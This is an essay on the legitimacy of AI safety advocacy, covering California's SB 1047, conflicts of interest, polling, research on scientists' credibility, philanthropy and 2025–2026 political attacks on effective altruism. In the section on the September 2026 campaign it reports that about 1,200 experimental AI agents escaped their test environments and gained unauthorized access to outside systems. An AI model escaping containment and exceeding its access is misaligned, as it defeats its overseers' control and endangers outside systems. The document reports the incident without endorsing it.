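Three days after the launch, Brandon Gorrell argued in Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. The bill required outside audits. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them, and that the auditors would mostly check whether a company had done the tests it claimed. Gorrell answered that somebody would have to supply the test results, and that a Gray Swan product called Shade looked well suited to this. He also thought Hendrycks might gain power over the whole industry by helping to set its standards. Pirate Wires later corrected the article's mistaken claim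 that a new state agency would designate the auditors.

Gray Swan (2024) published its response on July 25. The company took no position on SB 1047 and said it would not become a compliance auditor. It also said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. A supporter of the bill later valued the stake at about $20 million.

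Gorrell had identified a real conflict of interest, because Hendrycks was campaigning for a safety law while owning part of Gray Swan, a company that sold safety tools. Gorrell did not show that Hendrycks had shaped any provision to benefit the company. Hendrycks also gave up his shares, which makes greed an unlikely motive, since he could have kept them by stepping back from the bill. But he acted only after the press had raised the problem. Ian Hogarth had promised to divest when he was appointed to Britain's taskforce, which left less for a reporter to expose. Fortune (2024) was still recounting the accusation against Hendrycks in November, along with his decision to divest.

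The accusation seems to have bothered few legislators. Both houses passed the bill more than a month later, in late August. The state Senate's majority shrank from 32–1 on an earlier version to 29–9 on the final vote, but by then the bill's opponents had been lobbying all summer.

### What the polls measured

Both sides used polls to claim the public's support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, ran several. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a rival poll, which the polling firm described in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

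| Poll of California voters, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with the critic Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 62% | 25% |

The wording probably explains most of the difference. Rosenblatt's respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, and then that the bill could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", although small start-ups do not spend $100 million on training a model. AIPI's early questions were worded in the bill's favor, mentioning safety tests and catastrophic harm but none of the bill's drawbacks.

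The September poll is the most trustworthy. Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation, wrote the questions with AIPI's director. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* shows that 62% of respondents supported the bill after hearing that it might centralize power in the AI industry. On a separate question, 54% were more worried about people misusing AI, and 31% about big technology companies controlling it. When respondents learned which public figures supported and opposed the bill, its lead narrowed to 48% against 33%, even though Musk and two of the world's best-known AI scientists supported it.

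These results show that SB 1047 was popular, but the pollsters didn't ask voters whether they trusted the Center for AI Safety or minded that it had helped write the bill. Most voters had probably never heard of the Center. The polls therefore can't show whether it lost legitimacy among voters.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not a company was using the system for something risky. He wanted rules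 based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom did not mention effective altruism, Gray Swan or the bill's sponsors. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, and supporters of the bill found his stated reasons odd. Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. Most of the bill's opponents had wanted the state to leave small developers alone, and hardly any had asked it to regulate small models.

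If Newsom had other reasons, they more likely came from the people lobbying him than from anything Hendrycks did. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom attended during the pandemic, in breach of his own restrictions. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it the next day. The American Prospect, which was sympathetic to the bill, calculated that Lofgren and two of her co-signers had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms linked to the opposition. Newsom turned to the Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li to help design new rules. She had campaigned against SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million.

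The veto is therefore poor evidence that safety groups lost trust by seeking power. They had pursued the bill fairly openly, through an elected legislature and with most voters apparently on their side, and they lost to people with more influence over one official. Some of the bill's supporters drew a lesson nearly opposite to Ngo's. They thought they had lost because their opponents had spent decades building political connections while the safety movement had barely begun.

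Some of them talked of joining unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind a much broader bill. Ball urged them not to, and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protection, and looking for agreement on those. The fight had also improved the field's standing with part of the left. Socialists had suspected that people who warned about extinction were advertising Silicon Valley's products, but had now seen them oppose Google and Meta. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* presented the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", with the bill's supporters on humanity's side.

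### Ngo's harsher verdict in 2026

A later reader of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero in LessWrong's review of old posts. The reader thought Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep the issue from becoming partisan, but did not dispute his facts. In the United States, any subject that gets enough attention splits the parties, and advocates need attention to pass laws. If that is right, much of the hostility of 2025 and 2026 would have occurred whatever safety groups had done, and only a little of it counts as a legitimacy cost.

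Ngo himself became more critical of the field. By the end of 2025 he had resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold. In August 2026 he wrote *What just happened?*, in which he argued that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had spent a decade making AI more powerful while describing the work as safety. He wrote that colleagues had been too afraid of powerful people to object in public, and he included himself in the criticism. He had once voted down a forum post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he now felt "viscerally horrified" by how deferential he had been. His admission gives some support to readers who worried in 2024 about his employer's influence.

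In 2024 Ngo mostly warned that seeking power would backfire. Two years later he argued that some of the field's leaders did not deserve power, because people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted" with it, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He asked people to discuss openly what had gone wrong and, when deciding whom to work for or fund, to consider who was willing to have that discussion. One critic replied that better norms would achieve little by themselves, and that the field should learn to work with money and political power, with help from people who had regulated banks and nuclear plants.

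## What research on other causes shows about advocacy, funding and trust

Richard Ngo claimed in 2024 that AI safety groups seek more power than most advocacy movements, but he conceded that such different movements were hard to compare. Few experiments have tested how AI safety groups' conduct affects trust in them, but researchers have tested how people react when climate scientists campaign, when a journal endorses a presidential candidate, and when a researcher takes a company's money. The US conservative legal movement and the Gates Foundation are also long-running examples of private donors seeking influence over public decisions.

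### Scientists who argue for policies

Many climate scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear people will stop believing their research. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. One of the team wrote in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation, that over 1,200 American adults each read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, from reporting that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to recommending a specific policy.

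The level of advocacy made almost no difference to how people rated Wilson or scientists in general, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy study suggests*. He lost no credibility when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants, and only a little when he called for more nuclear plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported the researchers' conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But participants saw only one post by a stranger, so the study can't show what years of campaigning would do.

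*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), by the same group, tested four topics on 2,453 Americans. Wilson's newspaper article either gave only information, added a mild proposal, or added a controversial one. The controversial proposal lowered his credibility only when he called for a law requiring annual flu shots, by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. On severe weather, both kinds of proposal raised his credibility by about a quarter of a point. His credibility depended heavily on whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public.

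Advocacy also raised credibility slightly in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), in which 996 adults in the Netherlands read a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him more credible when he urged them to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own, but the gain came from people who already worried about climate change, and the appeal did not make readers more inclined to act. Advocacy can also reduce trust. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they did.

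Protest is riskier, although two recent experiments seem to conflict. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans descriptions of protests against oil and gas drilling. Respondents found a scientist who joined a protest, even one that led to arrests, as credible as a scientist who only endorsed it. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, pointed out that this design did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether, and added one.

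In their first experiment, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians slightly less competent than one who gave interviews and public lectures (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7). In the second, with 636, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15 for a scientist who was a helpful teacher and answered everyone's questions. They also trusted the activist's whole field less (5.13 against 5.52 out of 7). Part of the gap may reflect how appealing the teacher was, and the activist still scored well above the middle of the scale.

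### The higher price of party politics

Taking a side in an election did much more damage. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and showed the others an announcement of the journal's new design. Trump supporters who were told about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed, a large effect for one short message, and 0.63 lower on impartiality.

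They also acted on this distrust. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, but only 23% of those who knew of the endorsement did. Their trust in American scientists in general fell less, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* barely rose, and the endorsement changed almost nobody's opinion of either candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had.

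In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found a similar pattern for individuals. They asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Participants rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. The researchers replicated the main results with another 2,000 people. The 128 scientists they surveyed had expected a larger penalty.

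For AI safety groups, these results suggest that recommending a law does little harm to trust, while taking a party's side does a lot. The Center for AI Safety's sponsorship of California's SB 1047 resembled what Kotcher's scientist did. The super PAC's support for Carrick Flynn in Oregon was closer to *Nature*'s endorsement, although it came in a Democratic primary, where voters did not have to choose between parties. The sizes of the effects do not apply to AI safety groups, because the participants already had opinions about climate science or *Nature*, while very few Americans have heard of effective altruism. The experiments also sampled the general public and, in one case, journalists, whereas a senator's aide who deals with an organization every month can judge it on far more than one post.

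AI safety groups also differ from Wilson in that they openly say what they want to prevent. *Values in environmental research* found that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose some credibility, depending on whether the audience shares those values and whether the scientists' conclusions go against them. By that logic, a safety group would be most persuasive when it reported that a feared danger had turned out to be small.

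### Money, disclosure and discovery

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food. They varied which organizations would take part: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Including Kellogg's lowered the study's perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. People who thought the study less fair were also less willing to say the government should pay attention to its results, which is close to a measure of legitimacy. A second experiment, on genetically modified grain, found a drop of 0.73 points.

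The advocacy group raised perceived fairness in both experiments, by 0.41 and 0.27 points. The public evidently did not see a campaigning organization as tainted the way a company was. An AI safety nonprofit might have the same advantage until people learned that its funder owned part of an AI company.

Professionals react less consistently. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), 50 hospital clinicians read a description of an invented antidepressant trial. Those who read that the lead researcher had several financial conflicts and that the paper had been ghostwritten rated it about 31% less credible, though the sample was small. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with 393 responses from Dutch psychiatrists, mentioning industry funding made no significant difference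 to trust, perhaps because the psychiatrists already assumed that drug companies pay for drug trials. They did trust a trial less when it reported that the treatment worked.

Even honest advisers lose trust when they disclose a conflict of interest. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people, in which the advice was good and recipients could check that it was. Recipients still trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict, because they wondered what kind of person gets into such a position. They lost less trust if they learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. Open Philanthropy chose its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could hardly use that defense.

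Sah and Feiler also found that disclosure raises trust when it reveals that the advice costs the adviser money. A doctor who advises against a scan and mentions that he would have been paid for it looks more trustworthy. Dan Hendrycks sent a signal of this kind when he gave up his stake in Gray Swan while campaigning for SB 1047. Anthropic's qualified support for the same bill was a weaker signal, because it would raise trust only among people who believed the rules would hurt the company. Critics who thought safety rules protect large firms would have seen it as self-interested.

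Disclosing a conflict of interest voluntarily does not clearly help. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation anxiety* that disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but also pressured them to follow it, since refusing might look like an accusation. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or required by law. A congressional office might respond similarly to a fellow whose salary it does not pay. The main benefit of disclosure may be its effect on advisers. In an experiment with 248 participants described by Carnegie Mellon University, advisers who could choose their incentives and decide what to reveal tended to avoid conflicts and then advertise that they had none.

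The evidence that a hidden tie does more harm when a reporter finds it than when it is disclosed at the start is thin. Lacasse and Leo's clinicians learned about ghostwriting, a concealed tie, and ordinary conflicts in the same text, so the two effects can't be separated. *Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility* found a loss of credibility among experienced nurses as well. Sah and Feiler report that it makes little difference whether the adviser, a third party or a website reveals a conflict, but their study did not involve recipients discovering the conflict a year later. The best indirect support comes from Zhang, whose participants reacted most strongly to what they had not expected.

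*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Ian Hogarth's sale of his AI shares is an example of resolving one.

### The conservative legal movement

*The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes the strong positions that liberals held in the early 1970s in the law schools, the legal profession and public-interest law firms that the Ford Foundation had helped fund. Conservatives first responded by creating their own law firms, with money and board members from business. Teles considered most of these firms failures. They depended on local companies and tended to defend their sponsors' interests, so they didn't attract the best young lawyers or persuade judges that they stood for a principle. Michael Horowitz, a conservative lawyer, made much the same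 complaint in a report for one of the movement's donors around 1980.

The next efforts were more patient. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes in law and economics at leading universities, where conservative ideas could gain academic standing. In 1982 law students founded the Federalist Society, which held debates, invited liberals to speak, and as an organization took no position on cases or nominees. This restraint kept its quarrelling factions together and made it respectable on campus. Meanwhile its members got to know one another, and officials in the Reagan administration hired several of its founders, so the society could supply people for government without formally placing them.

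The Federalist Society became very influential. Leonard Leo, one of its longtime leaders, helped Donald Trump choose his judges, and a Supreme Court with three Trump appointees overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. By then the society had lost trust among liberals, and the court had lost it more widely. Gallup found that only 25% of Americans had confidence in the court in June 2022, down from 36% a year earlier. But the poll measured opinion of the court and its expected abortion ruling, and most respondents probably knew little about the society.

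The loss did little to reduce the movement's gains, because federal judges serve for life. In 2020 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed that judges should not belong to the Federalist Society or its liberal counterpart, but dropped the idea after more than 200 judges objected. The society's support from Trump, its most powerful patron, was less secure. In May 2025, after a court ruled against his tariffs, he attacked Leo and complained that the society had given him "bad advice" about nominees.

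AI safety groups can learn from the failure of the early law firms, which looked like mouthpieces for the companies that paid them. But they can't count on the protection that helped the legal movement withstand later losses of trust. A new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, and congressional fellows soon leave. The legal movement also had support from a political party that wanted its judges and from businesses that liked many of those judges' rulings, whereas AI safety groups often oppose the richest companies in their field.

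### The Gates Foundation in global health

The Gates Foundation put up $750 million to help launch Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, and took a seat on its board. Gavi has since helped vaccinate more than a billion children. The foundation also became one of the largest funders of the World Health Organization (WHO), mostly through grants for purposes it had agreed to in advance. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for eradicating malaria, a goal the WHO had largely abandoned decades earlier, and the head of the WHO endorsed it.

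In a memo that became public in 2008, Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, complained that the foundation had drawn leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". He argued that because their funding was linked, they had reason to protect one another's work, and independent reviews were becoming difficult. He described the foundation's decisions as "accountable to none other than itself". One of his examples was pressure on the WHO to recommend preventive malaria drugs for infants before he thought the evidence was good enough. The WHO recommended them in 2010, after further review. The foundation may therefore have been right about the drugs, but that does not resolve Kochi's complaint about how a funder influenced the agency.

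The Gates Foundation's fame also attracted hostility that had little to do with its conduct. In a YouGov poll in May 2020, 28% of Americans said they believed Bill Gates wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips in people. Neither this hostility nor the experts' criticism forced the foundation to retreat. Health agencies still needed its money, and needed it more after the United States moved to leave the WHO in 2025. That year Gates announced plans for the foundation to spend about $200 billion over two decades and then close.

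Kochi's complaint resembles Carla Zoe Cremer's account of researchers who feared offending Open Philanthropy. But the Gates Foundation's security is harder to copy, because its recipients could see children being vaccinated, while an AI safety group has to ask for credit for disasters that did not happen. The leading AI companies also no longer need philanthropists' money, though congressional offices that can't afford their own experts are in a position more like the WHO's.

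### The democratic case against big philanthropy

Whether a donor ought to have such influence is a separate question from whether the public trusts the donor. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argued that a large foundation is an exercise of power by the rich that ordinary citizens can do little to question. It has no voters or customers to answer to, its grantees have reason to flatter it, and the public pays part of the cost through tax deductions. Emma Saunders-Hastings went further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), arguing that generosity can damage equality between citizens even when it does good, because donors may treat recipients paternalistically or take over decisions that belong to the public.

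Reich also gave the best reply, which is that elected governments look to the next election and companies to their profits, so both neglect risky experiments and distant problems. A foundation can pay for such work and let democratic institutions decide what to do with the results. In 2015, research on the dangers of AI fit this argument well, because hardly any voters wanted it and few companies would have paid for it. Defenders can add that AI companies lobby too, and that legislators would hear mainly from those companies if philanthropists withdrew.

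This reply justifies some of AI safety funders' actions better than others. It works for research grants and works fairly well for the campaign for SB 1047, which left the decision to elected politicians. It is weaker for the draft text that RAND's staff privately gave the White House in 2023. Saunders-Hastings's objection would remain even if every provision in that text had been wise.

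## Accusations from the industry and the US government, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, journalists and academics led the criticism of AI safety groups' influence in Washington, and many of the academics wanted stricter rules on AI. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the same donors and personal ties to argue against such rules. OpenAI's lawyers also demanded to know that year who funded the company's critics, and in 2026 the Defense Department began attacking effective altruism (EA) by name.

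### Sacks's charges

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was accusing the company of scaring people into supporting rules that would benefit it and burden its smaller competitors. He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

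Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a rebuttal aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the administration and leaders across the political spectrum "want the same thing", as quoted in Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, also defended the company, but as a prominent Democratic donor he was unlikely to win over Trump's White House.

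Sacks could have made this charge against a company with no ties to effective altruism, because any company that asks for rules on its own industry invites it. The evidence about Anthropic was mixed. It had endorsed SB 53, a California law of September 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, but the law exempts small start-ups from this requirement. In 2023 Clark had opposed licensing, the proposal most likely to keep competitors out. Sacks came from venture capital, which invests heavily in AI start-ups, so people could suspect him of self-interest too.

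In November, Sacks turned from the company to the field's donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who had earlier accused EA's founders of misleading donors. She had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few philanthropists. Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor, and the others included Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

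Weiss-Blatt was right that a few donors dominated the field. Sacks's conclusion about public opinion doesn't follow, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also believed in the technology's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. He pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

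Adelstein also described the field as fragmented, while Weiss-Blatt called it "top down". Both descriptions can be true, because hundreds of groups can make their own decisions and still depend on the same few donors.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, also published an investigation of Horizon's government fellowships on November 6 and another on November 14 of a journalism fellowship that technology donors were funding.

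### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its move away from nonprofit status. In the summer of 2025, its lawyers began sending subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony) to groups outside the case. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

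In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. One was addressed to Encode and the other to him (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston learned about the subpoena on August 19, when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal documents (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, also received a subpoena.

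OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors were behind these groups. It asked Encode for documents about any part Musk had played in founding the group, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits* says that the company also asked about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and that its executives suspected Moskovitz too, although his philanthropy had once funded OpenAI.

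Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said the critics kept dodging the question "who is really funding them". Calvin answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe "that we are an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this", The Decoder reported.

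The questions about Musk were clearly relevant to the lawsuit, because a defendant can reasonably ask whether a group supporting its opponent is working with him. But the groups said OpenAI had also demanded their private communications about SB 53, a bill on which OpenAI had sent California its own comments. It is hard to see how those communications would help decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Kwon denied that the company had opposed the bill.

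By late October 2025 a judge was reconsidering how much OpenAI could demand, and the Midas Project had so far avoided handing over everything. But Field reported that Johnston had tried to insure his organization and been refused. A legal demand can do a lot of damage to a nonprofit with one employee, even if the nonprofit never has to comply in full.

OpenAI also lost some trust over the subpoenas. Months after the company completed its restructuring, the subpoenas were still among the reasons other nonprofits and foundations were worried about the new OpenAI Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. These organizations might otherwise have welcomed a rich new donor.

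### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that his department's AI "will not be woke". In February he gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the military's terms or lose $200 million, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful national security uses of its Claude models except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

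Hegseth brought effective altruism into the dispute on February 27, after the negotiations failed. In a post preserved on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Department of War*, he accused Amodei and Anthropic of using "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to pressure the military and mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

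Anthropic sued in March. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-center think tank, called the government's security allegations "flimsy" in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026).

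A month later the government won a parallel case over a designation it had made under a different rule. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted, by two votes to one, that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

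Effective altruism seems to have mattered little outside Hegseth's post, since the judges argued about contract restrictions, free speech and the reach of a security law. Hegseth had spent weeks attacking "woke" AI before he used the term "effective altruism". A company with no EA ties that refused the same two uses would probably have received similar treatment, with a different label.

### The September 2026 campaign

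In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that about 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who in 2024 had doubted the need for a crackdown, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a separate AI bill. On July 28, 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

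By mid-September, Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on September 14. "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his impeachments, Scribner reported.

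Officials then blamed the supposed hoax on effective altruists. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Press accounts quoted Hegseth's phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside these statements, although he had written it in February about the contract.

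The following week, a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's outside political advisers wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser described the Amodeis' family tie to Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried and listed abortion and veganism among the movement's supposed causes, without tying either directly to Amodei (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). A day after their report, Sibarium (2026) attacked Anthropic's philosophers in *'Suicidal Compassion'*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, for thinking that AI might be justified in rebelling against people.

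Anthropic had been distancing itself from EA since before Sacks's first attack. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in early 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." This suggests the association was already a burden, perhaps because of FTX and the OpenAI board crisis. But she had difficulty denying the connection convincingly because her husband had run the movement's largest funder.

### Two explanations for the attacks

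One explanation for the attacks is that AI safety groups brought them on by relying on a few donors and a small circle of friends, spouses and former colleagues. Another is that the industry and the administration would have attacked anyone who had a real chance of getting AI regulated.

The timing supports the second explanation. Karnofsky's tie to the Amodeis, the FTX scandal and the Washington network were all public by the end of 2023, but officials made little public use of them until somebody threatened to slow the industry. Sacks accused Anthropic two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, and the September campaign began within days of the AI leaders' calls for restraint. Nolan and Forlini explain that, besides worrying about China, the administration feared damaging a stock market that depended on AI companies, and that attacking EA was a way to discredit worries about AI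 before Congress acted on them.

Critics with no EA ties also came under attack, though not always to the same degree. OpenAI suspected Musk and Zuckerberg, neither of whom was a major EA donor, of funding its opponents. Trump's "hoax" remark applied to everyone who had warned of disaster, including Altman and Musk, but Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. The White House also thought Anthropic employed too many liberals and former Biden officials, and it had been fighting the company in court since March. EA was one of several reasons to single Amodei out, and it is hard to say how much it mattered.

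Even conservatives who worried about AI could be linked to effective altruism. In May 2026 a Washington Examiner article on the "odd origins" of Humans First, a campaign aligned with Trump's supporters, traced the campaign to effective altruists. If that history is accurate, the movement's network had reached further than most people realized. The article also gave opponents of regulation a way to dismiss a group whose politics they might otherwise have respected.

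The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published the best-documented case for the first explanation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) investigated Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, the two nonprofits that had given *Pacing the Frontier* "organizational support". Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, had worked at Longview Philanthropy and spoken at an EA conference in 2016. The other, Steven Adler, had donated to a political committee that received money from Anthropic. Encode's publicly listed supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn.

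Wang showed that people with EA connections helped to organize the letter, which is fair to report. But some of his links are weak. He counted an account on the EA Forum as evidence, and Longview had received its FTX money about two years before Hedley worked there. Organizing help from two small nonprofits also doesn't explain why 1,300 employees were alarmed enough to sign a letter that might have slowed their own companies. They signed it a week after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

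Not all the critics were motivated by opposition to regulation. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) attacked the movement from the left in *The Nation*, which did not want to help Trump protect AI companies. Futrelle presented the movement's excesses as far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Three weeks later, in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis described effective altruism as Silicon Valley's excuse for oligarchy. Both writers objected to the movement's closeness to wealth, and no change in its policy proposals would have satisfied them.

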